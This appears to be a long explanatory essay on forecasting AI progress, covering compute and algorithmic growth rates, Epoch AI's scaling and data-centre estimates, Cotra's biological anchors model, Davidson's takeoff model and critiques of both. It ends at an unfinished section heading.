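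Longer runs will probably stop contributing first. Epoch AI finds that frontier language models have trained for 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, but a run can become too long to be worthwhile. Suppose a developer wants the best model by a fixed date and can use only the chips and methods available when the run starts. Starting later means better chips and methods but less time. If these improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of a run of length L is proportional to:

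L × e^(−gL)

A training run that must finish by a fixed date gets the most effective compute when its length L is 1/g years, where g is the combined growth rate of methods and chips. With methods improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, so the best length is 0.71 years, about 8.6 months. Epoch's estimate is the same, with a range of 6 to 14 months, and Epoch expects runs to reach this limit around May 2027. If run length then stopped growing and nothing replaced it, growth in training compute would fall from 4.2-fold a year to threefold. Developers could keep up the old pace by adding more chips, but their spending would have to grow even faster.

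The falling price of computing is a steadier source of growth. If spending on training stayed flat and training runs stopped getting longer, compute would still grow by about 35% a year, doubling every 28 months instead of every six.

### Compute outside the main training run

Training compute describes a model well when most of the work goes into one large run on text, but developers now use much of their compute in other ways. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only 9.6% of it on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The share spent on final runs was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both Chinese companies. Experiments use chips less efficiently, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

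A company can therefore make its next training run several times larger by moving chips away from experiments, even if its total compute does not grow. If it instead puts added chips into experiments, its total compute will rise while the published figures for training compute stay flat.

Total training compute can also obscure growth in reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to reason. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, estimates that developers could increase reinforcement learning compute about tenfold before it matches the compute for the initial training on text. If reinforcement learning starts at a tenth of the initial training compute, a tenfold increase raises the total only 1.8-fold, from 1.1 to 2 times the initial training compute. A forecaster who looks at the total could mistake the resulting gains for better algorithms.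 Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the initial training, another tenfold increase raises the total 5.5-fold, and the cost rises accordingly.

Each FLOP also costs more in reinforcement learning, because the model generates its attempts one token at a time, which leaves chips idle for longer. Denain and Wu assume chip utilisation of 5% to 20% instead of 15% to 35%.

Running finished models, or inference, also uses a growing amount of compute. A model can do better if it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering, so its ability depends partly on compute that training estimates don't include. Epoch AI estimates that training, experiments and inference each use roughly a third of AI's electricity. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, in its November 2026 list of findings, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold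 in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Demand for tokens still appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Serving customers and training models therefore compete for the same chips.

### Measuring algorithmic progress

Effective compute includes the gain from better methods, which is harder to measure than the number of chips. The most direct way to measure it is to fix a level of performance and see how much compute successive methods need to reach it. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown took image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 and trained each until it matched AlexNet's performance. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, and across all six models the requirement halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7-fold a year.

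Estimates for language models are higher. Epoch uses threefold a year, with a range of two to six. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches about 3.5-fold from different evidence. It compares models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and finds that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with similar results in both families. The figure agrees with a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, which makes threefold a reasonable central value but does little to narrow the range.

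| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed halves every | Total gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (Hernandez and Brown) | 16 months | 13-fold |
| 2-fold | 12 months | 32-fold |
| 3-fold | 7.6 months | 243-fold |
| 6-fold | 4.6 months | 7,800-fold |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a blog post on Cotra's report, cites later research in which the speed of algorithmic progress varied about tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Researchers had already found the large efficiency gains, and a small network could match its performance, while much room for improvement remained at the frontier.

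Cotra expected narrow tests to overstate progress, because large groups of researchers can work directly on a simple benchmark but not on a general intelligence that nobody has built. She therefore assumed slower progress than Hernandez and Brown had measured. Her argument was sensible and may still apply to abilities that developers rarely test, but narrow tests understated progress in the language models of the early 2020s.

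Hard tasks are more relevant to human-level AI, but efficiency gains on them are harder to measure. If an old method would need more compute than researchers can afford to match today's performance, they can't compare the two methods directly. They have to extrapolate the old method's results far beyond the largest model trained with it, and a small error in the slope becomes a large error in the estimated efficiency gain. The choice of performance level also matters when measuring the cost of running models. Epoch finds that the price of reaching a fixed level has fallen by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Those figures also reflect cheaper chips and lower profit margins, so they don't measure progress in training.

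### Epoch's 2024 forecast and what companies have built

In 2024, Epoch examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by then. Epoch assessed only whether such runs would be technically possible, not whether anyone would pay for them.

| Limit | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) |
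|---|---|
| Power at one site (1 to 5 GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites (2 to 45 GW) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Supply of AI chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in passing data through the network | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

The last limit exists because a network's layers have to run one after another. Adding chips lets a developer process more text at once but does not shorten that series of steps, and beyond a certain point processing more text at once hardly helps the model learn.

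Epoch expected power to limit training runs before anything else did. Training Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 megawatts, and a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch assumed that chips would become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, that a switch to 8-bit arithmetic would double that efficiency, and that runs would last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed 24-fold, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts.

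Construction has so far kept up with this forecast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It expected SpaceX's Colossus 2 to reach the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026, and its *AI data centers* still described Colossus 2 as the world's largest site that November. At 40% utilisation, 1.1 million H100s could perform about 10^28 FLOP in nine months. If the largest training run grew fourfold a year from Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10^25 FLOP in late 2023, it would need about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026, or about a third of that capacity.

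Training runs over the next few years would need much more hardware. At the same utilisation, a nine-month run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs about 21 million H100s, or half that many with 8-bit arithmetic. By the end of 2025, companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s for all uses. If the capacity of the largest single site keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach the equivalent of 21 million H100s in early 2029, in time for a run to finish that year. If it doubles only once a year, it will reach that level in late 2030. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site that Epoch lists from companies' plans, would have the equivalent of 3.7 million at the start of 2028.

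Power has been less of an obstacle than Epoch feared. In 2024, Epoch expected all AI data centres in the US to have about 30 GW by 2030. By May 2026, some forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of that year, and OpenAI was planning for more than 10 GW in 2027. The record for power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, has 1.1 GW and cost $35 billion. Growth from 1.1 GW at the same pace would lead to a 6 GW site in about two years, which would cost about $190 billion at New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt.

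Chip production is growing more slowly than the leading companies' use of chips. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. In the 2024 study, the main bottlenecks were advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Memory has grown quickly since. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips (the speed at which they can read stored data) is growing 4.1-fold a year.

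OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to outgrow the industry because they started with a small part of it. Epoch estimates that they used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they had 20% and their compute keeps growing fourfold a year while the world's total triples, they would use all of it after 5.6 years. If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, they would do so after 3.4 years, in 2029. They cannot take every chip, so their growth would have to fall towards the industry's rate before then.

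### Capital spending and revenue

After that, fourfold growth would depend on how fast the whole industry can invest. Epoch expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach a yearly rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute each year, spending must triple annually for compute to grow fourfold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $9 trillion in 2029 and $27 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of today's world economy. Epoch considers such growth feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the economy dramatically. The largest cloud companies have raised their spending by about 70% a year, which, combined with falling chip prices, gives 2.3-fold annual growth in compute.

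Even 70% growth is hard to sustain from profits. Epoch projected in June 2026 that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. The companies would then have to fund further growth from savings, borrowing or new investors.

Revenue growth is the best argument that funding for more compute will continue. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year. They cite an estimate of almost $200 billion for all generative AI. Capital spending is about five times that estimate, but revenue has been growing faster. If revenue tripled every year and capital spending grew by 70% a year, revenue would catch up in 2.8 years. The comparison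 is rough, since the chips last for several years and some of them do other work, such as choosing advertisements.

Companies can also borrow against revenue they do not yet have. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt used to fund data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the project when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to limit AI compute in the near term. That seems right for 2026 and 2027, but most of the lenders wanted protection. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the $34.5 billion borrowed for them. Lenders without the guarantee, who are also repaid last, receive 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. If demand for AI fell sharply, Broadcom would lose sales while having to honour its guarantees. Loans on these terms would then probably disappear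 when developers most needed them.

### Deliberate pauses

Developers or governments could also slow the growth on purpose. In its 2025 report *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI judged that compute could keep growing until 2030, but it counted tight regulation and a change in investors' mood among the most credible reasons it might not.

The effect of a pause depends on what stops. If a company halts training for two weeks while construction continues, it loses two weeks, in which its compute would usually grow by about 5%. It can then resume on a larger cluster, so a short pause hardly changes a forecast measured in years. A legal cap on the size of training runs would keep the largest runs from growing for as long as it lasted, although developers could use the spare chips for experiments and inference. Halting construction would have the longest effect, because new sites take up to two years to build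 and suppliers would cancel their own expansion.

### The case for slowing after 2027

Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He argues that recent progress has relied on increases that developers cannot repeat cheaply. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as the initial training on text, developers can perhaps increase it tenfold again, since companies can afford a much larger run, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. After that, it can grow only as fast as total compute. Letting models reason for longer improves their test scores, but the cost rises steeply. He also thinks test scores overstate general progress, because reinforcement learning helps mainly with tasks that a program can check.

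In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he also argued that returns are poor because halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. This is too pessimistic if some of the error cannot be removed. In the corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, halving the part of the loss that larger models and more data can remove takes about 50 times as much compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, that increase takes less than three years, while a millionfold increase takes ten.

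*Slowdown After 2028* bases a similar forecast on compute itself. In its forecast, training compute grows three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029, so an increase that once took six years would take 20 to 25. Fourfold annual growth would fall to between 1.4-fold and 1.6-fold, close to what cheaper chips would provide if spending stopped rising.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues that progress would remain fast even if investment levelled off as a share of the economy. Better algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 3 each year and better hardware by 1.4, so it would grow tenfold every 1.6 years. This is a good argument against expecting progress to stop, but it still implies a slowdown. In the Epoch figures that Astral Codex Ten uses, compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so effective compute grows tenfold in about one year.

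The reply also assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate even if compute grew far more slowly. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, which take up most of OpenAI's research compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* uses a model in which halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion as compute growth, the reply's 1.6 years would become 3.7 years.

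| Assumption | Growth of compute | Algorithmic progress | Years for a tenfold rise in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trends continue | 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| Investment levels off, algorithms unaffected | 1.4-fold | 3-fold | 1.6 |
| Investment levels off, algorithms slow in proportion | 1.4-fold | 1.3-fold | 3.7 |

Researchers don't yet know which of the last two rows is more accurate, because compute and algorithms have improved together throughout the period they have measured. The difference is small for a threshold ten times today's effective compute, but for one a million times today's, the wait is about 10 years in the first of those rows and 22 in the second.

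## From compute to a date: the biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on biological anchors, written for Open Philanthropy, estimates when an AI developer will be able to afford to train a transformative model, meaning one whose many copies would together have at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Her median estimate of about 2050 became the best-known AI timeline of the early 2020s.

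Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* divides her question into how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, and when somebody will be able to afford that much, given that computing gets cheaper, methods improve and budgets grow. The biological anchors model gives the probability that enough compute will be affordable by a given year, though a developer would still have to use it successfully.

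### Six estimates of the compute required

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) treats the human brain as proof that some amount of computation can produce general intelligence. The compute that trained the brain could mean the computation done during one person's childhood or over the whole of evolution, so she makes six estimates and weights each by her probability that it best describes the compute required.

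| Anchor | What it compares training with | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | A network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | A brain-sized network with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
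| Long-horizon network | A brain-sized network with feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More compute than the evolution anchor | Not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second, in line with Carlsmith's central estimate, does 10^24 FLOP in its first billion seconds, or 32 years. Cotra multiplies this by 1,000 because AI systems learn much less efficiently than people. GPT-3, for example, was trained on text that would take a person about 3,000 years to read, and it still could not do most office jobs.

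For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumes that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one had the nervous system of a tiny worm, performing 10^4 FLOP per second. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 10^41 FLOP. This total leaves out the compute needed to simulate the world the animals lived in. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* questions that omission. Cotra thought a model that works only with text, code, images or video would need little simulation of this kind.

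The three neural-network anchors, which hold 65% of the weight, use a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much information as a person does in one second. Cotra sets it at about 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14, which is slightly fewer than the number of synapses in the brain. K × P^α is the number of training examples the model needs. With K at 1,700 and α at 0.8, this comes to about 6.5 × 10^14, or about two per parameter.

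H is the effective horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. It differs from the time horizon that METR measures. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback immediately, while one that runs a company might have to wait years for feedback on its strategy. Cotra finds every value from one second to several years plausible and calls this her biggest source of uncertainty. Since compute is proportional to H, that range alone changes the compute estimate by a factor of about a hundred million.

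Cotra's argument for a long horizon is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Standard training methods are much less efficient, so developers would have to use them to find a model that itself learns more efficiently. Natural selection did something similar in animals, with feedback only once a generation. There are also good reasons to expect a shorter horizon. People can reward a model for steps that usually lead to good results, as parents reward children for doing homework. A long decision can be broken into short pieces of reasoning, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones. Cotra settled on the medium horizon as the most likely.

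For a horizon of 8.8 hours (about 32,000 seconds), the middle of that range, the formula gives 10^16 × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10^14, or about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra's simulation, which draws the inputs from wide ranges, has a median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP, about a seventh as much.

The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and the long horizon but cuts the parameter count to 750 million, because evolution searched through compact genomes instead of whole brains. Cotra doubts that researchers could quickly design anything so compact. If they could, training a mouse-sized model to learn new video games as fast as a person should have cost only two or three million dollars in 2020, but nobody had managed it.

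She also lowered the probability that a small amount of compute would be enough to train a transformative model. DeepMind used 10^23 FLOP for its StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar, and if that were enough, some company would already have built a transformative model or at least made a fortune trying. She therefore ruled out amounts below 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of amounts between 10^23 and 10^27. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution and 10% of the short-horizon anchor's. The adjustment was reasonable, although it assumes that companies would have noticed the opportunity.

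### When developers could afford it

The second half of the model projects three trends from 2025 to 2100:

- **Spending.** The most expensive training run costs $1 billion in 2025. Spending then doubles every two years, until it reaches 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.
- **Hardware prices.** The price of a given amount of compute halves about every two and a half years, and levels off after falling a millionfold.
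- **Algorithmic progress.** The compute needed for a given result halves every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, up to a limit that also depends on the anchor.

For each year, the model compares the compute a developer could afford with a probability distribution for the compute that training requires. According to Epoch AI, this gives an 8% chance that the required compute is affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

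The medium-horizon anchor is the best one to work by hand because its median is near the middle of the whole distribution. The three cheaper anchors have a combined weight of 35%, and half of the medium anchor's 30% brings the total to 50%. The calculation has five steps, with algorithmic halving set at three years:

1. Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, gives Cotra's estimate of the compute a dollar would buy in 2025 as 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP. A $1 billion run would then use 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP.
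2. Five years of algorithmic progress since 2020 make each FLOP worth 3.2 times as much. The run's effective compute is 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP.
3. The anchor's 3 × 10^34 FLOP is 2.5 million times higher.
4. Each year, spending grows 1.41-fold, a dollar buys 1.32 times as much compute, and methods become 1.26 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these raise effective compute 2.35-fold a year.
5. The wait is ln(2.5 million) / ln 2.35 = 14.7 / 0.855, or 17.2 years. A developer could afford the run in 2042.

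By then the run would cost about $390 billion. US GDP was about $21 trillion in 2020, so at 3% annual growth Cotra's spending cap of 1% of GDP would be about $400 billion in 2042, and spending could not keep doubling for much longer.

The price in the first step comes from Cotra's 2022 update. In 2020, she estimated 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which would improve to about 4 × 10^17 by 2025 if prices halved every two and a half years. Using that 2025 figure and applying the cap moves the date to 2046. The full model's median is later still, probably because its spending growth slows over time and its algorithmic progress runs into limits.

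### Cotra's update and the superforecasters' inputs

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040. She had found three reasons to think computing was cheaper than she had assumed. Nvidia's A100 chip was two to three times as powerful as the V100 she had used as a reference, large companies paid two to three times less than the public rental price, and developers were using about half of their chips' peak speed instead of a third. Together, these differences meant that a dollar bought 6 to 13 times as much computing. She also became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025.

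That same year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. About 30 of them answered questions that correspond to Cotra's inputs. Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model but kept Cotra's estimates of the compute required.

| Input after 2025 | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
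| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Compute needed for a given result halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Median date from the model | 2050 | About 2090 |

Cotra's 2.5-year figure for spending is an average over the whole period, including the later years when growth slows. Most of the 40-year difference in dates comes from the forecasts of spending and compute prices, with spending the largest single cause. The superforecasters expected the largest training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but Epoch estimates that the largest run had already cost more than that in 2023. Many of the superforecasters had started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier, whereas Cotra had asked how much a company would pay if it expected to get a transformative model in return. Her approach predicted the investment boom much better. The superforecasters'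 forecast of algorithmic progress was closer to what happened, although they were asked only about image classification.

### Davidson's model of gradual automation

In Cotra's model, AI does not speed up its own development. Chips get cheaper and methods improve at the projected rates even when AI systems are close to transforming the world. Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, removes that assumption. In his model, people, money and AI systems all contribute to better hardware and software.

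Davidson also replaces the single threshold with a gradual rise in the share of tasks that AI can do. In his model, full automation of the economy requires 10^36 FLOP with older methods, a figure consistent with Cotra's anchors. The "effective-compute gap" is the increase in compute needed to go from 20% automation to 100%. *Takeoff speeds update*, a later rerun of the model, gives his central estimate of the gap as a factor of 10,000, with another factor of 100 between 1% and 20%. On these figures, AI can do 1% of tasks at 10^30 FLOP and 20% at 10^32. Davidson based his estimate of the gap on seven considerations, including how ability changes with the size of AI models and with brain size among animals.

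As AI crosses the gap, two kinds of feedback speed up its progress. Useful systems attract investment, which pays for larger training runs and more chip factories. These systems also take over part of the research on chips and algorithms, so effective compute grows faster and AI can do still more of the research.

The second kind of feedback is weak at first because people still have to do the remaining tasks, so most of the acceleration comes when nearly all the tasks are automated. As a simplified example, suppose a research project consists of ten equally long steps, one after another, and AI does some of them instantly. Automating two steps cuts the project to 80% of its original length, automating nine cuts it to 10%, and automating all ten removes the human delay.

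Crossing a 10,000-fold gap in effective compute would take ten years at the 2.5-fold annual growth that *Takeoff speeds update* attributes to the original model. Davidson expected it to take about three, with significantly superhuman AI within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. So his short transition depends heavily on the feedback. *Takeoff speeds update* also uses more recent data from Epoch, which put growth at about 12-fold a year. At that rate, effective compute would cross the same gap in less than four years without any help from AI.

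Astral Codex Ten reports that the feedback moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The size of the gap is the least certain part of the model, because nobody has measured how the share of automated tasks changes across such a wide range of compute. Without feedback, a million-fold gap would take about fifteen years to cross instead of ten.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that biological quantities do not constrain how people will build AI. The amount of computation that brains and evolution use depends on how biology works, and engineers will work differently. Similarly, an aircraft designer cannot work out how much fuel an airliner will burn from how much food a pigeon eats. On this view, averaging six such quantities is no better than using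 one, because none of them is relevant to the machine that researchers will eventually build.

Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did. He gave few numbers, but Scott Alexander's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, mentions that Yudkowsky had offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, "not totally seriously".

Alexander answered a simpler version of the objection, which holds that the difficulty lies in finding the right method. In the same essay, he points out that a program could in principle play perfect Go by searching every possible sequence of moves, but it would need an impossible amount of compute. Finding a better method therefore means reducing the compute needed for something that is already possible. Cotra's model includes this kind of algorithmic progress, so the reply is a fair defense of the model's structure. It helps with the date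 only if forecasters can predict the rate of progress, and Yudkowsky's concern is that a new approach might need thousands of times less compute than current ones.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the report useful. He explained why in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. Training one enormous model with 2020 methods is a brute-force approach. If it would work with a given amount of compute, a better approach would need less, so the date when brute force becomes affordable is a rough latest date.

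Cotra has some evidence for the upper bound. AlphaStar could beat strong human players at a complicated game, yet by her count its entire training used less computation than animal brains performed in one second of evolution. She estimates a 10% chance that 2020 methods would need more compute than the evolution anchor.

Karnofsky's defence rebuts the claim that the anchors carry no information, provided that compute keeps growing. But it leaves the earliest date unknown, and that is the date Turchin would plan for. The defence is also hard to reconcile with Cotra's presentation of 2050 as her median, because if 2050 were the latest date, her median should have been earlier.

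### What the forecast got wrong

John Crox published a report card on Davidson's model in 2025, comparing its inputs with Epoch's data. In 2026, Scott Alexander used Crox's figures to review Cotra's report as well on Astral Codex Ten. By Epoch's measurements, effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, combining 3.6-fold growth in compute with a 3.0-fold improvement in algorithms. Alexander found that Cotra and Davidson had come close on spending and hardware prices. They had not accounted for training runs getting longer, and they had expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when the actual figure was about 200%.

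He blames the late date mainly on Cotra's underestimate of algorithmic progress. We can estimate how much of the error this explains by using the medium-horizon anchor and taking Grok 4 as the largest training run of 2025. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly an eighth of what Cotra had expected from a $1 billion run. But algorithms improved threefold a year for five years, so each FLOP achieved as much as 243 FLOP in 2020, compared with about three at Cotra's rate. Grok 4's effective compute was therefore about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP, ten times her figure for 2025.

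| Effective compute in 2025 | Yearly growth afterwards | Anchor reached |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast, 1.2 × 10^28 | 2.35-fold (all of Cotra's rates) | 2042 |
| Estimate from Grok 4, 1.2 × 10^29 | 2.35-fold (all of Cotra's rates) | 2040 |
| Estimate from Grok 4, 1.2 × 10^29 | 5.6-fold (Cotra's compute growth, threefold algorithmic progress) | 2032 |
| Estimate from Grok 4, 1.2 × 10^29 | 10.7-fold (Epoch's rates) | 2030 |

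Correcting the inputs moves the date about 12 years earlier, from 2042 to 2030. Only two of those years come from changes that had already happened by 2025, while the other ten depend on recent growth continuing.

Alexander is right that algorithmic progress was Cotra's largest error, but she also underestimated growth in compute. Her rates for spending and prices multiply to 1.9-fold growth in compute a year, about half of Epoch's 3.6-fold. She was close on each factor, but small yearly differences compound, and she left out longer training runs. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 57% of the gap between 2.35-fold and 10.7-fold combined yearly growth, and compute for 43%.

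Cotra had warned readers about these inputs. Her announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, described the numbers as "very much in flux", and she wrote in the report that, of its four main components, "I have spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". An early critic also noted, in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, that she had put most of her effort into the compute required and relatively little into the three trends.

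A later discussion on Astral Codex Ten defends Cotra on the grounds that only one study of algorithmic progress existed at the time. She mentioned a second, by Katja Grace in 2013, but the fastest rate she drew from it was a halving every 13 months, or 1.9-fold progress a year. None of the evidence she cited pointed to threefold progress a year. But she also lengthened Hernandez and Brown's halving time from 16 months to between 2 and 3.5 years. If she had kept the 16 months, and her other figures had stayed the same, the medium-horizon anchor would have given 2036 instead of 2042. Threefold progress would have given 2031. So about half of this error came from the evidence available in 2020 and half from her adjustment to it.

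*Takeoff speeds update* reruns Davidson's model and separates the effect of changing the growth rates from the effect of lowering the compute needed for full automation. The original model predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. Using Epoch's growth rates alone brings that forward to late 2034. The rerun also assumes that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Estimating the compute needed for full automation from that starting point lowers it from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. That change alone gives 2032, and both together give late 2028. After allowing for a slowdown in compute growth and a range of scenarios, the final estimate is about 2030.

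The second change is harder to accept than the first. Epoch measured its growth rates, but the 2.5% is a judgment, described in the rerun as hard to ground empirically, and it lowers the threshold 5,000-fold. The second change also means that the threshold starts from what current AI systems can do and no longer depends on the brain, which partly answers Yudkowsky's objection.

The evidence so far suggests that most of Cotra's error came from her inputs. She was right that AI would improve mainly through larger training runs and that better methods would multiply the effect of compute. With accurate growth rates, her model would have given a date around 2030. But nobody yet knows whether any of her anchors marks the level at which a model becomes transformative, so the structure as a whole remains unconfirmed. Alexander's impression is that the anchors fit how far AI seems to have come and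 how far it still has to go.

The 2030 date also depends on uncertain assumptions about algorithmic progress and investment. If algorithmic progress has been twofold a year, the low end of Epoch's range, the date becomes 2032, and if it has been sixfold, the high end, the date becomes 2028. Reaching the anchor in 2030 would take a training run of about 4 × 10^29 FLOP, twice the size Epoch judged feasible by then. Investment could also level off. If it did so at the start of 2028, effective compute would have grown 10.7-fold a year for two and a half years after Grok 4's release in July 2025, to about 4.5 × 10^31 FLOP, and the anchor would still be about 670 times higher. If compute then grew 1.4-fold a year and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, closing that gap would take four and a half years, until 2032. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute growth, to about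 1.3-fold a year, it would take more than ten years, until 2038, only four years before the date from Cotra's own rates.

The anchors that require the least compute can already be tested. Grok 4's effective compute was 12 times the lifetime anchor's median, and no transformative model has appeared, which supports the low weight Cotra gave that anchor. If the largest training run has reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026, its effective compute is about 3 × 10^30, a third of the short-horizon median. At recent growth rates, developers would pass that median in 2027. The short-horizon anchor also most closely matches how developers train language models. If training runs well above 10^31 effective FLOP do not produce a transformative model, the longer horizons and their later dates will become more likely.

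## Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

Correcting Cotra's growth rates moves her date to about 2030 if effective compute keeps growing exponentially. Some forecasters instead expect the growth rate itself to rise, so fast that the fitted curve reaches infinity within decades. Others expect an S-curve, which starts out like an exponential and then levels off. The choice of curve can affect the date more than any of the numbers, and past data often fit more than one curve.

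### Three growth equations

In each equation, x is the quantity that grows, t is time in years and dx/dt is the speed at which x increases. The simplest is exponential growth:

dx/dt = rx

The growth rate, which is the yearly increase divided by x, stays at r however large x becomes.

Hyperbolic growth adds a small number e, greater than zero, to the exponent:

dx/dt = rx^(1+e)

The growth rate is now r × x^e, which rises as x rises. Solving the equation shows that x reaches infinity after a finite time:

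years to infinity = 1 / (e × current growth rate)

If e is 1 and x is now growing at 2% a year, x reaches infinity in 50 years. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before (25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25), so infinitely many doublings take a total of 50 years.

Logistic growth produces the S-curve:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K)

K is a ceiling on x. While x is far below K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. The yearly increase is largest when x is half of K, and it shrinks towards zero after that.

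Forecasters cannot tell an exponential from the start of an S-curve using early data. In this example, all three quantities start at 1 and initially double every year (r = 0.693).

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.9 | 31.0 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

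After five years the three values are within about 3% of each other, but ten years later the largest is 34 times the smallest. While x is small compared with the ceiling K, an S-curve falls short of the exponential by a fraction of roughly x/K. If the measurements have errors of 10%, the ceiling therefore can't be detected until x passes about a tenth of K, when fewer than four doublings remain.

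### Von Foerster's doomsday

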